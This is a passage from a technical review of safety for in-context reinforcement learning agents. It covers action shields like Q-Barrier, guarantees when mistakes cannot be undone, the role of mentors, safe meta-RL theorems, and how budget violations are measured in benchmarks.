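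In simulations that included unseen dynamics, this method achieved a better trade-off between return and safety than the baselines. But it assumes the designer knows which states are unsafe, and in the ICRL benchmarks this is what is unknown. Its theory also concerns the long-run average cost per step, which a finite number of early collisions doesn't change.

### Q-Barrier and its soft rule

Q-Barrier replaces the written model with learned cost critics. In the Q-Barrier paper, Kwon and colleagues train these critics together with a SCARED policy, then freeze all the weights. At each step of deployment, the shield does the following:

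1. An encoder converts the context and the current state into a vector, the *latent state*. The policy and the critics each receive their own projection of it.
2. Four critics predict the cost-to-go of every candidate action, and the shield uses the highest prediction, $\hat Q^+(a)$. In SafeDarkRoom, the candidates are all the available moves. For the robots, they are eight actions sampled from the policy.
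3. The *margin* of an action is the remaining budget minus its predicted cost-to-go, $b(a) = B - \hat Q^+(a)$.
4. The shield reweights the policy's probabilities and samples from the result:

$$\pi_{\text{soft}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{-[-b(a)]_+}$$

(For the robots, the shield leaves out the factor $\pi(a)$, because the samples already reflect the policy's preferences.)

An action with a predicted cost within the remaining budget keeps its full weight. For every unit of predicted overspending, the weight shrinks by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. A-Lag, by contrast, looks only at the next step's cost. With a remaining budget of 3, the rule works like this:

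| Predicted cost-to-go | Predicted overspending | Policy's probability | Shielded probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

With the shield, the agent almost never chooses the highest-cost action, but about half of its choices are still predicted to exceed the budget, compared with 80% without the shield. The average predicted cost falls from 4.0 to about 2.6, which is within the budget.

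The code is more lenient than the formula because it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the environment. With a factor of 1.25, the probabilities in the example become 0.32, 0.63 and 0.05. The shield now makes the second action more likely than it was under the policy alone, even though its predicted cost exceeds the real budget. The probabilities also depend on the units of cost. If every cost and budget were ten times as large, the probability of the second action would drop to 0.17. The code rescales costs before comparing them, so the choice of scale determines how strict the soft rule is.

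Kwon and colleagues also tested a hard rule, which removes all candidates with a negative margin. If that removes all of them, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. In the example, the agent would always take the first action. The two rules performed similarly in most environments, but with the HalfCheetah the hard rule had both a higher return and a higher cost, perhaps because the critics' predictions were less reliable there.

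### The one-step margin theorem

Let $b_Q(t)$ be the margin of the action chosen at step $t$, and $b_V(t+1)$ the largest margin among the candidates at the next step. The theorem states that

$$b_V(t+1) \;\ge\; b_Q(t) - \Delta_{\text{bell}}(t) - L_Q\,\varepsilon_{\text{pred}}$$

The *Bellman error* $\Delta_{\text{bell}}$ is the amount by which the step's actual cost, plus the lowest predicted cost-to-go at the expected next latent state, exceeds the original prediction. A positive value means the prediction was too low. The expected latent state comes from a learned dynamics model with error at most $\varepsilon_{\text{pred}}$. Q-Barrier uses this model in training and in the proof, but not to choose actions. The constant $L_Q$ limits how much the predicted cost can change when the latent state changes.

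Suppose the remaining budget is 3 and the chosen action has a predicted cost-to-go of 1, so its margin is 2. The agent immediately hits an obstacle, which adds a cost of 1, and the critics predict a further cost of 0.5 from the expected next state. The Bellman error is then $1 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$. If error in the dynamics model can change the predicted cost by at most 0.2, the next margin is at least 1.3.

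These errors add up over an episode. If they average 0.2 per step and the initial margin is zero, the bound allows a 30-step episode to exceed its budget by up to 6. The soft rule adds another term, the *selection gap*, which is the predicted cost of the chosen action minus the lowest predicted cost among the candidates. In the worked example with three actions, this gap averages about 1.6 for a single decision.

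The theorem holds even for a useless critic. If a critic predicted zero cost everywhere, each collision would count as a Bellman error of 1, and the episode bound would only limit the total cost to the number of collisions. An operator who wanted a guarantee would need a limit on the errors in the new environment before the agent acts there, which the theorem doesn't provide. Kwon and colleagues write that their analysis "does not certify closed-loop safety". The soft shield can also choose actions with a negative margin, and the theorem uses the actual remaining budget, while the code uses an enlarged one.

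They measured a related error on the test tasks, with discounted costs. The critics' predictions were high enough to satisfy the Bellman condition on about 90% of steps with the Point, Car and Ant robots, 72% in SafeDarkRoom and 71% with the HalfCheetah.

### Results against SCARED

In three of the five environments, Kwon and colleagues report averages over the whole deployment:

| Environment | Return, SCARED | Return, Q-Barrier | Cost per episode, SCARED | Cost per episode, Q-Barrier |
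|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

Q-Barrier improved both return and cost in SafeDarkRoom and with the Ant. With the HalfCheetah, it lowered cost by 81.0% but also lowered return by 39.0%. Its critics were probably too pessimistic there. About a quarter of the actions it took had a negative margin, yet its actual cost averaged only 0.35, against an average budget of 2.5. On roughly a fifth of decisions with budget remaining, none of the eight candidates passed the test, and sampling 16 didn't help.

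With the Point and Car robots, Q-Barrier initially had a higher cost than SCARED. With the Point, its cost averaged 2.99 from the third episode on, compared with 4.0 for SCARED. With the Car, it averaged 2.37 from the second episode on, compared with 2.95. In a separate comparison across budgets, Q-Barrier's total return was 36.3% higher with the Point and 10.1% higher with the Car, but its average cost over the whole deployment was only 2.1% and 1.0% lower. If the two comparisons are similar enough to combine, the higher initial cost offset nearly all of the later reduction. With the Point, Q-Barrier would have incurred roughly a dozen more units of cost than SCARED over the first two episodes. Q-Barrier's average cost over a deployment stayed within the budget at most budget levels and exceeded it mainly when the budget was close to zero.

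The shield's share of the improvement is less clear, because Q-Barrier also trains the policy with additional objectives. In SafeDarkRoom, a version with these objectives but no barrier had a return of 0.81 and a cost of 2.00. It achieved about two-thirds of the gain in return over SCARED but none of the reduction in cost, so the barrier seems to matter for safety there. For the Point and Car, the differences from SCARED probably come mostly from training. In a test with only one candidate, where the shield can't change the action, at least 99.5% of the policy's own proposals passed while budget remained, so the shield would have had little to correct.

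Q-Barrier also isn't independent of the policy in the way a classical shield is, because its policy and critics share an encoder. If the encoder represents an unfamiliar context poorly, both can fail at once. Kwon and colleagues ran the Point and Car for 100 episodes, although their training contexts covered only about 20. With the Point, the cost rose from 1.7 in episode 20 to 11.5 in episode 100, and the return fell by almost half. With the Car, the return fell from 0.91 to 0.05. The context window stayed at its training length of 1,500 steps, so limiting the history didn't prevent the decline.

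### Selecting a safer context

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) presents a method that changes the policy's context instead of filtering its actions. It uses a pretrained decision transformer with a learned world model, so the agent can generate imaginary trajectories from its starting state. The method assigns each state and action an *energy*, which is lower the more likely they are under the model, and treats low energy as a sign of safety.

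In the first stage, the agent generates several imagined trajectories, picks the one with the lowest peak energy, and keeps a short segment that ends at the peak. It then generates more trajectories that continue from this segment and scores each by how often it meets a *Lyapunov condition*, which requires a measure of danger not to increase from one step to the next. The agent uses a segment of the highest-scoring trajectory as its prompt. The weights stay fixed, and the basic version needs no cost data.

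Han and colleagues bound the probability that the selected trajectory leaves the low-energy region, assuming that the Lyapunov value changes by at most a fixed amount per step. The bound applies to an imagined trajectory, so it limits real collisions only if the world model is accurate and familiar behaviour is safe. If the training data contain many collisions, colliding may also have low energy.

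The effect was modest. Averaged over 12 Safety Gymnasium tasks, the cost fell from 1.24 to 1.03 and the share of failed runs from 89% to 87%. Randomly chosen prompts lowered the cost to 1.13, which is more than half of the same reduction. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* claims consistent reductions in cost and failure in its abstract, but the failure rate rose on three of the 12 tasks. The method did more for a transformer that already took a cost limit as input, lowering its average cost from 1.18 to 0.90, which is below the benchmark's limit of 1. On a second benchmark, cost fell from 1.04 to 0.37, but return also fell by half.

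This method carries an additional risk with an ICRL agent, which uses its context as evidence about the current room. An imagined path through free cells might therefore lead the agent to treat obstacles in the real room as free cells.

### How blocked actions change the history

Every action a shield blocks also changes the policy's later context, which may give the agent histories unlike those in pretraining. If the shield changes 5% of actions, 64% of 20-step episodes will contain at least one change. No one appears to have isolated the effect of these changes on an ICRL agent, so what follows is a hypothesis.

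Suppose the policy proposes a move north and the shield makes the agent stay put. If the context records the executed action, its information about the room is correct but includes no collision to the north. The policy may therefore propose the same move repeatedly, and the shield has to block it each time. If the context instead records the proposed action, it shows a move north that left the agent where it was, which falsely suggests a wall.

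For agents that update their weights, Alshiekh and colleagues considered either penalising the blocked action or crediting it with the reward of its replacement. They concluded that the shield has to stay active after training in both cases. A designer could similarly add an artificial cost to an ICRL agent's context whenever the shield blocks an action. The agent might then learn to avoid the action, but any false alarm would also appear in its context as a real cost.

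Recording executed actions should harm an ideal Decision-Pretrained Transformer the least. Its inferences about the room remain valid as long as the shield, like the policy, uses only the observed history. If the shield knows the map, its interventions carry information about hidden obstacles that the model was not trained to interpret. A student trained by algorithm distillation may be more sensitive, because it has learned how a teacher's actions change with experience. If the shield steers the student around obstacles it has never touched, its history could look like that of a teacher late in learning, and the student might stop exploring too early.

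Carr and colleagues' experiments with switching off a shield suggest that agents can come to depend on it. Removing the shield suddenly after 1,000 episodes led to 1,867 violations during training, compared with 27 when it was phased out gradually. Those agents were updating their weights, so the result may not carry over to a frozen policy. The shield also improved what the agents experienced. In a maze with traps, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but it reached the goal after about 47 steps with it. An ICRL agent might likewise benefit from a context with fewer accidents and more successes.

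Q-Barrier provides only indirect evidence on whether the histories a shield alters harm a frozen policy. In SafeDarkRoom, Kwon and colleagues used the shield while collecting training data, so the policy learned from shielded histories. With the robots, they sampled only one candidate during training, so the shield could not change any actions until deployment. The HalfCheetah's proposals failed the test most often, and it also lost the most return. Harm from altered histories would explain that loss, but overly pessimistic critics would explain it equally well. To tell these apart, an experimenter could give the same frozen policy shielded and unshielded histories from the same task and compare the actions it proposes before the shield intervenes.

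## Guaranteeing safety at every step when mistakes are irreversible

In the grid world, an agent that hits an obstacle can step back, and every episode starts in the centre. If one cell were a pit with no way out, an agent that entered it would stay there, even between episodes. In-context learning depends on using the record of past mistakes, but after this mistake the agent would have no further episodes in which to use it. Its knowledge of pits therefore has to come from its weights, from warning signs in the grid or from someone else.

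### Guarantees that depend on a fresh start

The regret and violation bounds for constrained MDPs add up the losses of separate episodes. Each episode begins from the same distribution of starting states, so a mistake can ruin at most the rest of that episode. SOOPER's safety theorem also relies on a reset after every episode. Wendl and colleagues point out that some earlier methods made even stronger assumptions. One required a manual reset at every time step, and another required an "emergency stop" action that can halt time in any state.

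Theories without episodes usually assume that the agent can return to states it has left. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP *ergodic* if some policy leads from any state to any other. Under this assumption, an algorithm can explore by favouring states it has rarely visited. Moldovan and Abbeel write that researchers present the assumption as a harmless technicality, although most physical systems would break before the exploration was complete. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* also notes that the assumptions made about MDPs vary but all include some form of ergodicity.

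One trap is enough to break a regret bound. Suppose an agent must leave its starting cell through one of two doors. One leads to the goal, which is worth 1 in every episode, and the other leads into the pit. The doors look the same, and the goal is equally likely to be behind either. With resets, an agent that picks the wrong door picks the other one next time, so its expected regret is 0.5 however long it runs. Without resets, an agent that first picks a door in episode $j$ has an expected regret over $K$ episodes of

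$$(j-1) + \frac{K-j+1}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{K}{2}$$

An agent that never picks a door has a regret of $K$, so no algorithm can do better than linear regret here.

"Non-ergodic" can also mean that the average across many agents differs from what a single agent experiences over time. Suppose a trading agent's capital either doubles or halves in each episode, with equal probability. There is no trap, because one good episode makes up for one bad one. Across many agents, the average capital grows by 25% per episode, or about 70,000-fold over 50 episodes. But the median agent ends with its starting capital, and any single agent's long-run growth rate is zero. The average is high because of a few very lucky agents, so it is a poor guide for an operator who runs only one.

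States that cannot be left can also be harmless. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls an MDP *recoverable* if the best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every state. An MDP with a one-way door between two equally good rooms is recoverable, even though the agent can never return to the first room. The MDP with the pit is not recoverable, because an agent in the pit can no longer earn any reward.

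### The arithmetic of ruin

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of falling into the pit in each episode, and the fall has a cost of 1. The expected cost per episode is 0.01, well within a budget of 0.05. The chance of surviving 50 episodes, however, is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

so an operator who deployed 1,000 such agents would lose about 395 of them. If the agents used the whole budget, with a 5% risk per episode, only 7.7% would survive. To keep the total risk over 50 episodes at 1%, the risk $p$ in each episode has to satisfy $(1-p)^{50} = 0.99$, which gives about 0.02%. This is roughly 250 times stricter than the budget.

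A constraint on the average cost over the deployment is even weaker. An agent that walks into the pit in its first episode incurs a cost of 1 and none afterwards, so its average cost over 50 episodes is 0.02, which is within budget. Its cumulative violation, measured without cancellation, is 0.95 and never grows, which easily meets the usual standard of sublinear growth.

Learning can reduce the risk over time, but the total risk across all episodes has to stay bounded. If the risk in episode $k$ is $0.01/\sqrt k$, the agent has an 88% chance of surviving 50 episodes and a 14% chance of surviving 10,000, and it is certain to fall eventually. If the risk instead shrinks as $0.01/k^2$, the agent has a 98.4% chance of never falling. The average risk per episode goes to zero in both cases, so a theorem showing only this would hold for both agents.

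### Exploring enough to be optimal everywhere

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that the conflict between thorough exploration and survival goes beyond particular algorithms. They call an agent with policy $\pi$ *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment with computable probabilities,

$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

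where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $V^\pi$ is the value of the agent's policy from that point on, and $V^*$ is the best value still achievable. An agent in the pit satisfies this condition, because no other policy would do better from there. The regret calculation with the two doors compares the agent with the best policy from the start, so it does count the loss.

A theorem by Cohen and colleagues relies on the No Heaven Assumption, which says that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome "incapacitation", because an advanced agent that cannot destroy itself has probably lost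 many other abilities.

An agent that must be optimal in every computable environment has to keep trying every action sequence. However long it has behaved well, some computable environment fits its history but would give a much higher reward for a sequence it has not tried recently. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent must try the sequence repeatedly. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, one of them eventually will.

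No ICRL system is known to have this kind of optimality. Pretraining gives a transformer a strong prior over its tasks, and its limited context prevents it from accumulating evidence indefinitely. The theorem therefore does not imply that an ICRL agent will destroy itself. But it is a reason not to require an agent to eventually find the best policy in every possible environment, because such an agent could not explore safely.

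A frozen policy can have a related problem simply because its softmax output layer gives every action a probability above zero. With a finite number of possible contexts, these probabilities have a positive minimum, so an agent that samples its actions and keeps returning to the edge of the pit will eventually fall in. If its chance of falling is 0.001 at each step beside the pit, it has a 63% chance of falling within 1,000 such steps, even if the context shows exactly where the pit is. Always taking the most probable action would remove this source of risk, but it would also remove the random variation that some ICRL agents use to explore.

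### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel's remedy is to restrict exploration to policies from which the agent can probably return. The agent has a belief $b$, which assigns probabilities to possible dynamics $P$. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is *$\delta$-safe* if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim b}\big[\Pr(\text{reach home with } \pi_r \text{ from } S_T)\big] \ge \delta$$

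where $S_T$ is the agent's state when the operator recalls it at time $T$, after it has followed $\pi_o$ from home. ($\delta$ is a probability here, not a budget.) A learner pilot does something similar by hovering a model helicopter just above the ground, where shutting it down still leads to a safe landing.

They rule out three simpler definitions with small examples:

- A list of safe states and actions isn't enough, because the same action can be safe in one plan and unsafe in another that repeats it too often.
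- A way back may exist under every possible set of dynamics, but if it is a different way in each, the agent doesn't know which one to take.
- Planning with the average of the possible dynamics can make an unsafe policy look safe.

Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is efficient to check. They plan with the average dynamics but subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose an action leads home under some of the possible dynamics and into the pit under the others. Under the stricter condition, the action's chance of return counts as 97% if the agent gives the first group a probability of 99%, and as zero if the agent gives that group 50%.

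In the grid world with one pit, this method would hardly let the agent move. If the pit is equally likely to be in any of the 80 cells around the start, the first step carries a 1.25% risk, so a 99% safety level rules out any plan that is certain to take that step. The agent needs a way to learn about a cell before entering it. Moldovan and Abbeel stress this point, and allow beliefs in which the dynamics of different states are correlated. If the ground sloped towards the pit, for instance, a few steps could reveal where it was. In their experiments, which included exploring Martian terrain, the method explored better than classical ones. But the algorithm replans after every step and applies the same safety level each time, so small risks can add up as they do in the ruin calculation.

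Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, define safety for policies that depend on the history, as ICRL policies do. They draw a task at random, keep it fixed, and ask for the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state. This probability depends on the state $s$ and on the belief $b$ about the task. For the safest possible policy, it satisfies

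$$Q^*(s,b,a) = g(s,b) \sum_{o} P(o \mid s,b,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',b',a')$$

where $g$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 if it isn't, $o$ is the next observation, and $s'$ and $b'$ are the state and belief that follow from it. Each observation updates the belief, so the way back can depend on what the agent sees as it goes. If a signpost at the far end shows which of two paths leads home, this definition counts the trip as safe, while a fixed return policy would have to guess.

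This equation is hard to learn from directly because repeated updates need not converge to a single solution. Li and colleagues therefore use a discounted version, which equals the probability that the agent stays safe until a random stopping time, with probability $1-\gamma_h$ of stopping after each step. Discounting can hide small risks that accumulate over time. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, an agent that has a 0.01% chance of ruin at every step has a discounted safety of 99.0%, but its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is only 90.5%. The probability is also an average over the belief, so it can be high even if failure is certain in a rare room. The theory uses the exact belief, but the practical algorithm uses a learned summary of the context, and an error in this summary can make a dangerous action look safe.

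Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues published in 2022, aims to keep the total cost within budget with probability 1. It adds the remaining budget to the state and makes the reward minus infinity once the budget is exhausted. If a fall uses up more than the whole budget, any policy with a nonzero chance of falling has a value of minus infinity. Training a network requires a finite penalty, though, which brings back the trade-off between safety and reward. With a penalty of 100, a 1% chance of falling lowers the expected return by only 1, so training will favor taking that risk if it earns more than 1 in extra reward.

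### Asking a mentor

An agent can avoid testing a dangerous action itself if it can ask someone who knows the answer. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control for varying lengths of time, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor and its probability of handing over control goes to zero. This result does not limit the risk in the first 50 episodes, and Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor.

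Cohen and Hutter add pessimism in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent considers a set of plausible world models and picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. If the agent is pessimistic enough, then with high probability it never causes an event that has never happened in its history, even if the designers did not think to forbid it. The proof depends on an assumption about the agent's class of world models, and the agent again relies on a mentor to make progress.

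In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. With a payoff of 0.99 in each of 50 rounds, the product is 0.605, the same figure as in the ruin calculation. The agent can ask a mentor a limited number of questions.

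"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, an algorithm that does not constantly ask a mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The paper also gives an algorithm for cases where the mentor's policy belongs to a class that can be learned in the standard online setting, where mistakes are not fatal. Its regret and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero as the run gets longer.

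In the grid world, an agent could ask about every cell before entering it for the first time. It would need at most 80 questions, which is 8% of the steps in 50 episodes and 0.8% of the steps in 500. But the agent must remember the answers. If its context holds only 100 steps, it will forget that a cell is safe and have to ask again, so the share of steps spent asking may not fall. If it has learned to ask only early in a deployment, it may forget an answer and not ask again.

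The mentor also has to know the new room. An operator with a complete map could build a shield and would not need a mentor. Asking for help is more useful when a person can recognise danger on sight but could not model it in advance.

### Safety of every adapted policy

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one, and theorists have proved guarantees that apply during adaptation. Early results bounded only averages, such as the constraint violation averaged over tasks in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024).

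Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, prove a stronger property that they call *anytime safety*. Their method starts from a trained meta-policy and changes it in a series of adaptation steps. With a single cost constraint, the policy after one step is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(f(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{\eta}\big(A(s,a) - u\,A_c(s,a)\big)\Big)$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the score the meta-policy gives to an action. The *advantage* $A$ is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average from that state, and $A_c$ is the same quantity for cost. The multiplier $u$ sets the weight on cost, and a larger $\eta$ makes the change smaller. Unlike A-Lag's penalty, the cost advantage includes costs that come after the next step.

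If the current policy is within budget on the new task and the designer has chosen the step size properly, the next policy is also within budget and earns at least as much reward. By the same argument, this holds for every later policy. To make the first policy safe, the training problem requires the meta-policy to stay within budget on every task, not just on average.

The designer has to choose between strict safety and reward. If the meta-policy must satisfy the budget exactly, every adapted policy is safe, but the theorem compares its reward only with that of the best policy that stays below the budget by some margin. If the meta-policy may exceed the budget by that margin, the theorem compares the adapted policy's reward with the true optimum, but the adapted policy may exceed the budget too. The margin depends on the task distribution and contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which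 is 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

"Anytime" means at every adaptation step, not at every time step in the environment. Each adapted policy has an acceptable *expected* cost, so an agent with a 1% chance of ruin per episode can satisfy the theorem at every adaptation step. Computing the closed-form step also requires the reward and cost advantages for the new task. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, say the guarantee assumes that the test task is known. In practice, the agent would have to estimate the advantages from experience, and poor estimates could lead to an unsafe step.

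Ni and Kamgarpour remove this assumption by mixing fixed policies. In simulation, they collect a set of tasks that covers the task distribution, train a good policy for each, and train one cautious policy that satisfies the constraint on all of them with a margin. On the new task, the agent picks the task-specific policy with the highest predicted reward as its candidate. Before each episode, it chooses at random between the candidate and the cautious policy. The candidate's probability starts at zero, and the agent raises it as long as the observed rewards and costs match the predictions. If they don't, the agent drops the candidate.

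They prove that, with high probability, every mixture the agent uses satisfies the constraint. They also prove a matching lower bound, which shows that halving the safety margin multiplies the required number of samples by at least about four. In a seven-by-seven grid world, their method learned faster than three other safe methods.

This theorem does not cover irreversible mistakes either, because every test episode starts afresh. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a safety margin of 1, and ignoring approximation errors, the candidate policy's first non-zero share of episodes is $1/41$, or 2.4%. The agent follows this largely untested policy from start to finish in those episodes. If the policy led into the pit, only 29% of agents would survive 50 episodes at this share, even though the mixture satisfies the constraint on expected cost.

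### What a distilled agent could inherit

Xu and Zhu's proof concerns an update rule designed to keep the next policy within budget. A frozen transformer changes its behaviour whenever a new transition enters its context, and nothing limits the size of that change or checks its expected cost. One surprising reward could make the agent behave quite differently. To guarantee safety at every step, someone would have to prove that, for every task and every history the agent might produce, no addition to the context can raise the expected cost above the budget.

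Parts of the method could still be useful. A designer could require the policy to be safe on every training task when its context is empty, which corresponds to the constraint on the meta-policy. The designer could also apply the reweighting formula to the frozen network's outputs, as A-Lag applies its own rule, but this would require accurate critics for the new task.

All the positive results depend on knowledge from outside the deployment. Vignola and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the dynamics.

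| Result | Outside knowledge | What a student would still need to have proved |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel: probable return | A prior belief that matches the environment | It rejects the actions its teacher would reject, even after the evidence has left its context |
| Li and colleagues: probability of lasting safety | The task distribution and a signal that shows whether the current state is safe | Its summary of the context is as good as the exact belief for safety decisions |
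| Sauté RL: budget kept with probability 1 | The cost of every step, and a policy that never exceeds the budget | It gives zero probability to any action that could exceed the budget |
| Plaut and colleagues: few questions, little added risk | A mentor whose policy is learnable | It asks in unfamiliar situations, including those its teacher never met |
| Xu and Zhu: every adapted policy within budget | A first policy that is safe on all tasks, and the advantages for the new task | No new transition in the context makes it unsafe |
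| Ni and Kamgarpour: every mixture within budget | A policy that is safe on all tasks with a margin, and a test task from the training distribution | The candidate policies stay the same between episodes |

Ni and Kamgarpour's method is the easiest to combine with frozen weights, because it never changes the policies. But an ICRL agent that keeps its context behaves differently in each episode, so its costs in past episodes don't establish the cost of its next policy. The operator could clear the context after every episode to keep the policy fixed, but this would prevent all learning across episodes.

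When mistakes are irreversible, a student only has to avoid fatal actions, not match its teacher at every step. Suppose a deployment has at most 40 steps at which one option is fatal. If the student takes that option with a probability of at most 0.025% each time, the total risk is at most 1%. This is easier to achieve than a close match on all 1,000 steps, since harmless differences no longer count. However, the limit has to hold for every history the student can produce, and the imitation theorems only control an average over histories like those in the training data.

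Those data can also train a student to explore as if falls were reversible. If a teacher trains in a simulator that returns it to the centre after every fall, the history that the student imitates may contain dozens of falls, each followed by a fresh start. Reinforcement pretraining has the same problem if the simulator resets the agent between the episodes of a trial, but the designer can change the incentive. With a reward of 1 per episode and resets, a 1% risk of falling in the first episode lowers the expected total reward by 0.01. If a fall instead ends all reward for the rest of a 50-episode trial, the same risk lowers it by 0.5. This gives the agent a much stronger reason to be careful, but it does not guarantee safety.

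Distilling a teacher that asks for help may be the most promising option, because the rule "ask before entering a cell that is not in the context" works in any room. The student would need an action for asking, and its context would have to include the answers. The training histories would also have to vary in how long the teacher keeps asking, or the student could learn to stop asking after a fixed number of steps. That shortcut would fail in training if some histories introduced a new kind of hazard late and showed the teacher asking again.

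## Testing for violations during adaptation

Every guarantee about irreversible mistakes leaves something unproved about a distilled student, so an operator also has to measure how often the agent exceeds its budget. The test has to cover the period when the agent is learning, and small choices in how the operator runs it can hide the worst episodes.

### Running the test

The distillation paper by Kwon and colleagues, which introduced A-Lag, has the most detailed test so far. A test of this kind goes as follows:

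1. Choose test tasks outside the training distribution, and tune nothing on them.
2. Fix a budget for each deployment before it starts. Kwon and colleagues draw it at random from the training range, and every method faces the same tasks and budgets.
3. Start with frozen weights and an empty context. Keep the context when an episode ends, and clear it only before the next deployment. An agent that carried its context into a new room would have evidence about the wrong room.
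4. Record the cost of every episode from the first. In the Q-Barrier paper, Kwon and colleagues claim equal or lower cost than SCARED in all five environments "after a short context window". With the Point and Car robots, this leaves out the early episodes, in which Q-Barrier had the higher cost.
5. Repeat this on many tasks and with several trained models. For DarkRoom, the distillation paper has 15 deployments on each of 32 test tasks with each of three trained models. That makes 1,440 deployments, or 72,000 episodes, per method.

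### What the shared benchmark tests

All three papers on safe ICRL use versions of the benchmark that Moeini and colleagues introduced with SCARED. Earlier Dark Room tests held out some goal cells, but both training and test goals came from across the whole grid. Moeini and colleagues object that if the training goals are on the black squares of a chessboard, an agent can reach a goal on a white square by interpolating between the neighbouring black squares.

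They therefore shift the whole layout. The probability that a cell at distance $d$ from the centre contains the goal or an obstacle is proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$ in training and $e^{\alpha d}$ in testing, with $\alpha = 0.5$. They prove that the two distributions stop overlapping as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, but 0.5 is far from that limit. On the nine-by-nine grid, excluding the starting cell, the formula puts 19% of training goals and 62% of test goals on the outermost ring, so the agent has practised on edge goals, only less often. The proof uses the squared distance, however, and if the code does too, fewer than one training goal in a thousand is on the outermost ring. The DarkRoom version in the distillation paper is stricter in one respect, because none of its test goals occurred in training.

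In the running tasks, the hidden speed limit is a default value multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 1.0. Moeini and colleagues hold out some of these factors for testing. They classify the held-out tasks as unseen but in-distribution, because an agent can handle a held-out limit by interpolating between the limits on either side.

The benchmark's most important omission is mistakes whose effects outlast the episode. Each reset returns the agent to the start, undamaged and with a full budget, so there is nothing like the pit. A tester could add one by letting certain cells end the whole deployment, and then count the deployments that survive. The benchmark is also easier because the obstacles don't move during a deployment and the cost signal reports every collision immediately and without error. Moeini and colleagues warn that their method does not remove the risk from unmodelled hazards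 or adversarial conditions.

### Four measures of cost

Let $C$ be the cost of an episode and $\delta$ the budget. Four numbers describe how an agent spends:

- *Mean cost* is the average of $C$ over all episodes.
- *Violation rate* is the share of episodes in which $C > \delta$.
- *Excess cost* is the average of $[C-\delta]_+$, which is the cumulative violation without cancellation, divided by the number of episodes.
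- *First-episode cost* is the average of $C$ over first episodes only.

The violation rate and the excess cost are related. An episode within budget has an excess of zero, so only episodes over budget contribute to the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[[C-\delta]_+\big] = P(C > \delta)\;\mathbb{E}\big[C-\delta \mid C > \delta\big]$$

Excess cost is the violation rate times the mean amount by which violating episodes exceed the budget. An agent that exceeds its budget by 20 in 10% of episodes and one that exceeds it by 5 in 40% of episodes both have an excess cost of 2.

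First-episode cost should be reported separately because averaging over a deployment can hide it. An agent that exceeds its budget only in the first episode has a violation rate of 10% over ten episodes but 2% over fifty. Kwon and colleagues show costs by episode only as curves. In these, A-Lag's violation rate and excess cost drop after the first episode in all five environments. With the Ant, Safe AD's violation rate drops in the second episode but then rises for the rest of the deployment.

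A tester should report return alongside all of these, since an agent that does nothing incurs no cost. In DarkRoom, the constrained decision transformer exceeded its budget in 10.8% of episodes, less often than Safe AD or A-Lag, but its final return was 0.01, so it almost never found the goal.

None of the four numbers directly measures whether the formal constraint holds, because it limits the expected cost of each episode on a given task. To test that, someone would have to run the same task with the same budget many times and average the costs of the first episodes, the second episodes and so on separately. The distillation paper runs 15 deployments per task but draws a random budget for each, so they can't be used for this test.

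### Results that depend on the measure

The table gives the test results for Safe AD and A-Lag, which adds a penalty on predicted cost to the distilled policy. The mean overspend is the excess cost divided by the violation rate.

| Environment | Violation rate: Safe AD | Violation rate: A-Lag | Mean overspend: Safe AD | Mean overspend: A-Lag | Excess cost: Safe AD | Excess cost: A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
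| DarkRoom | 22.9% | 18.0% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Point | 13.9% | 13.7% | 30 | 28 | 4.20 | 3.88 |
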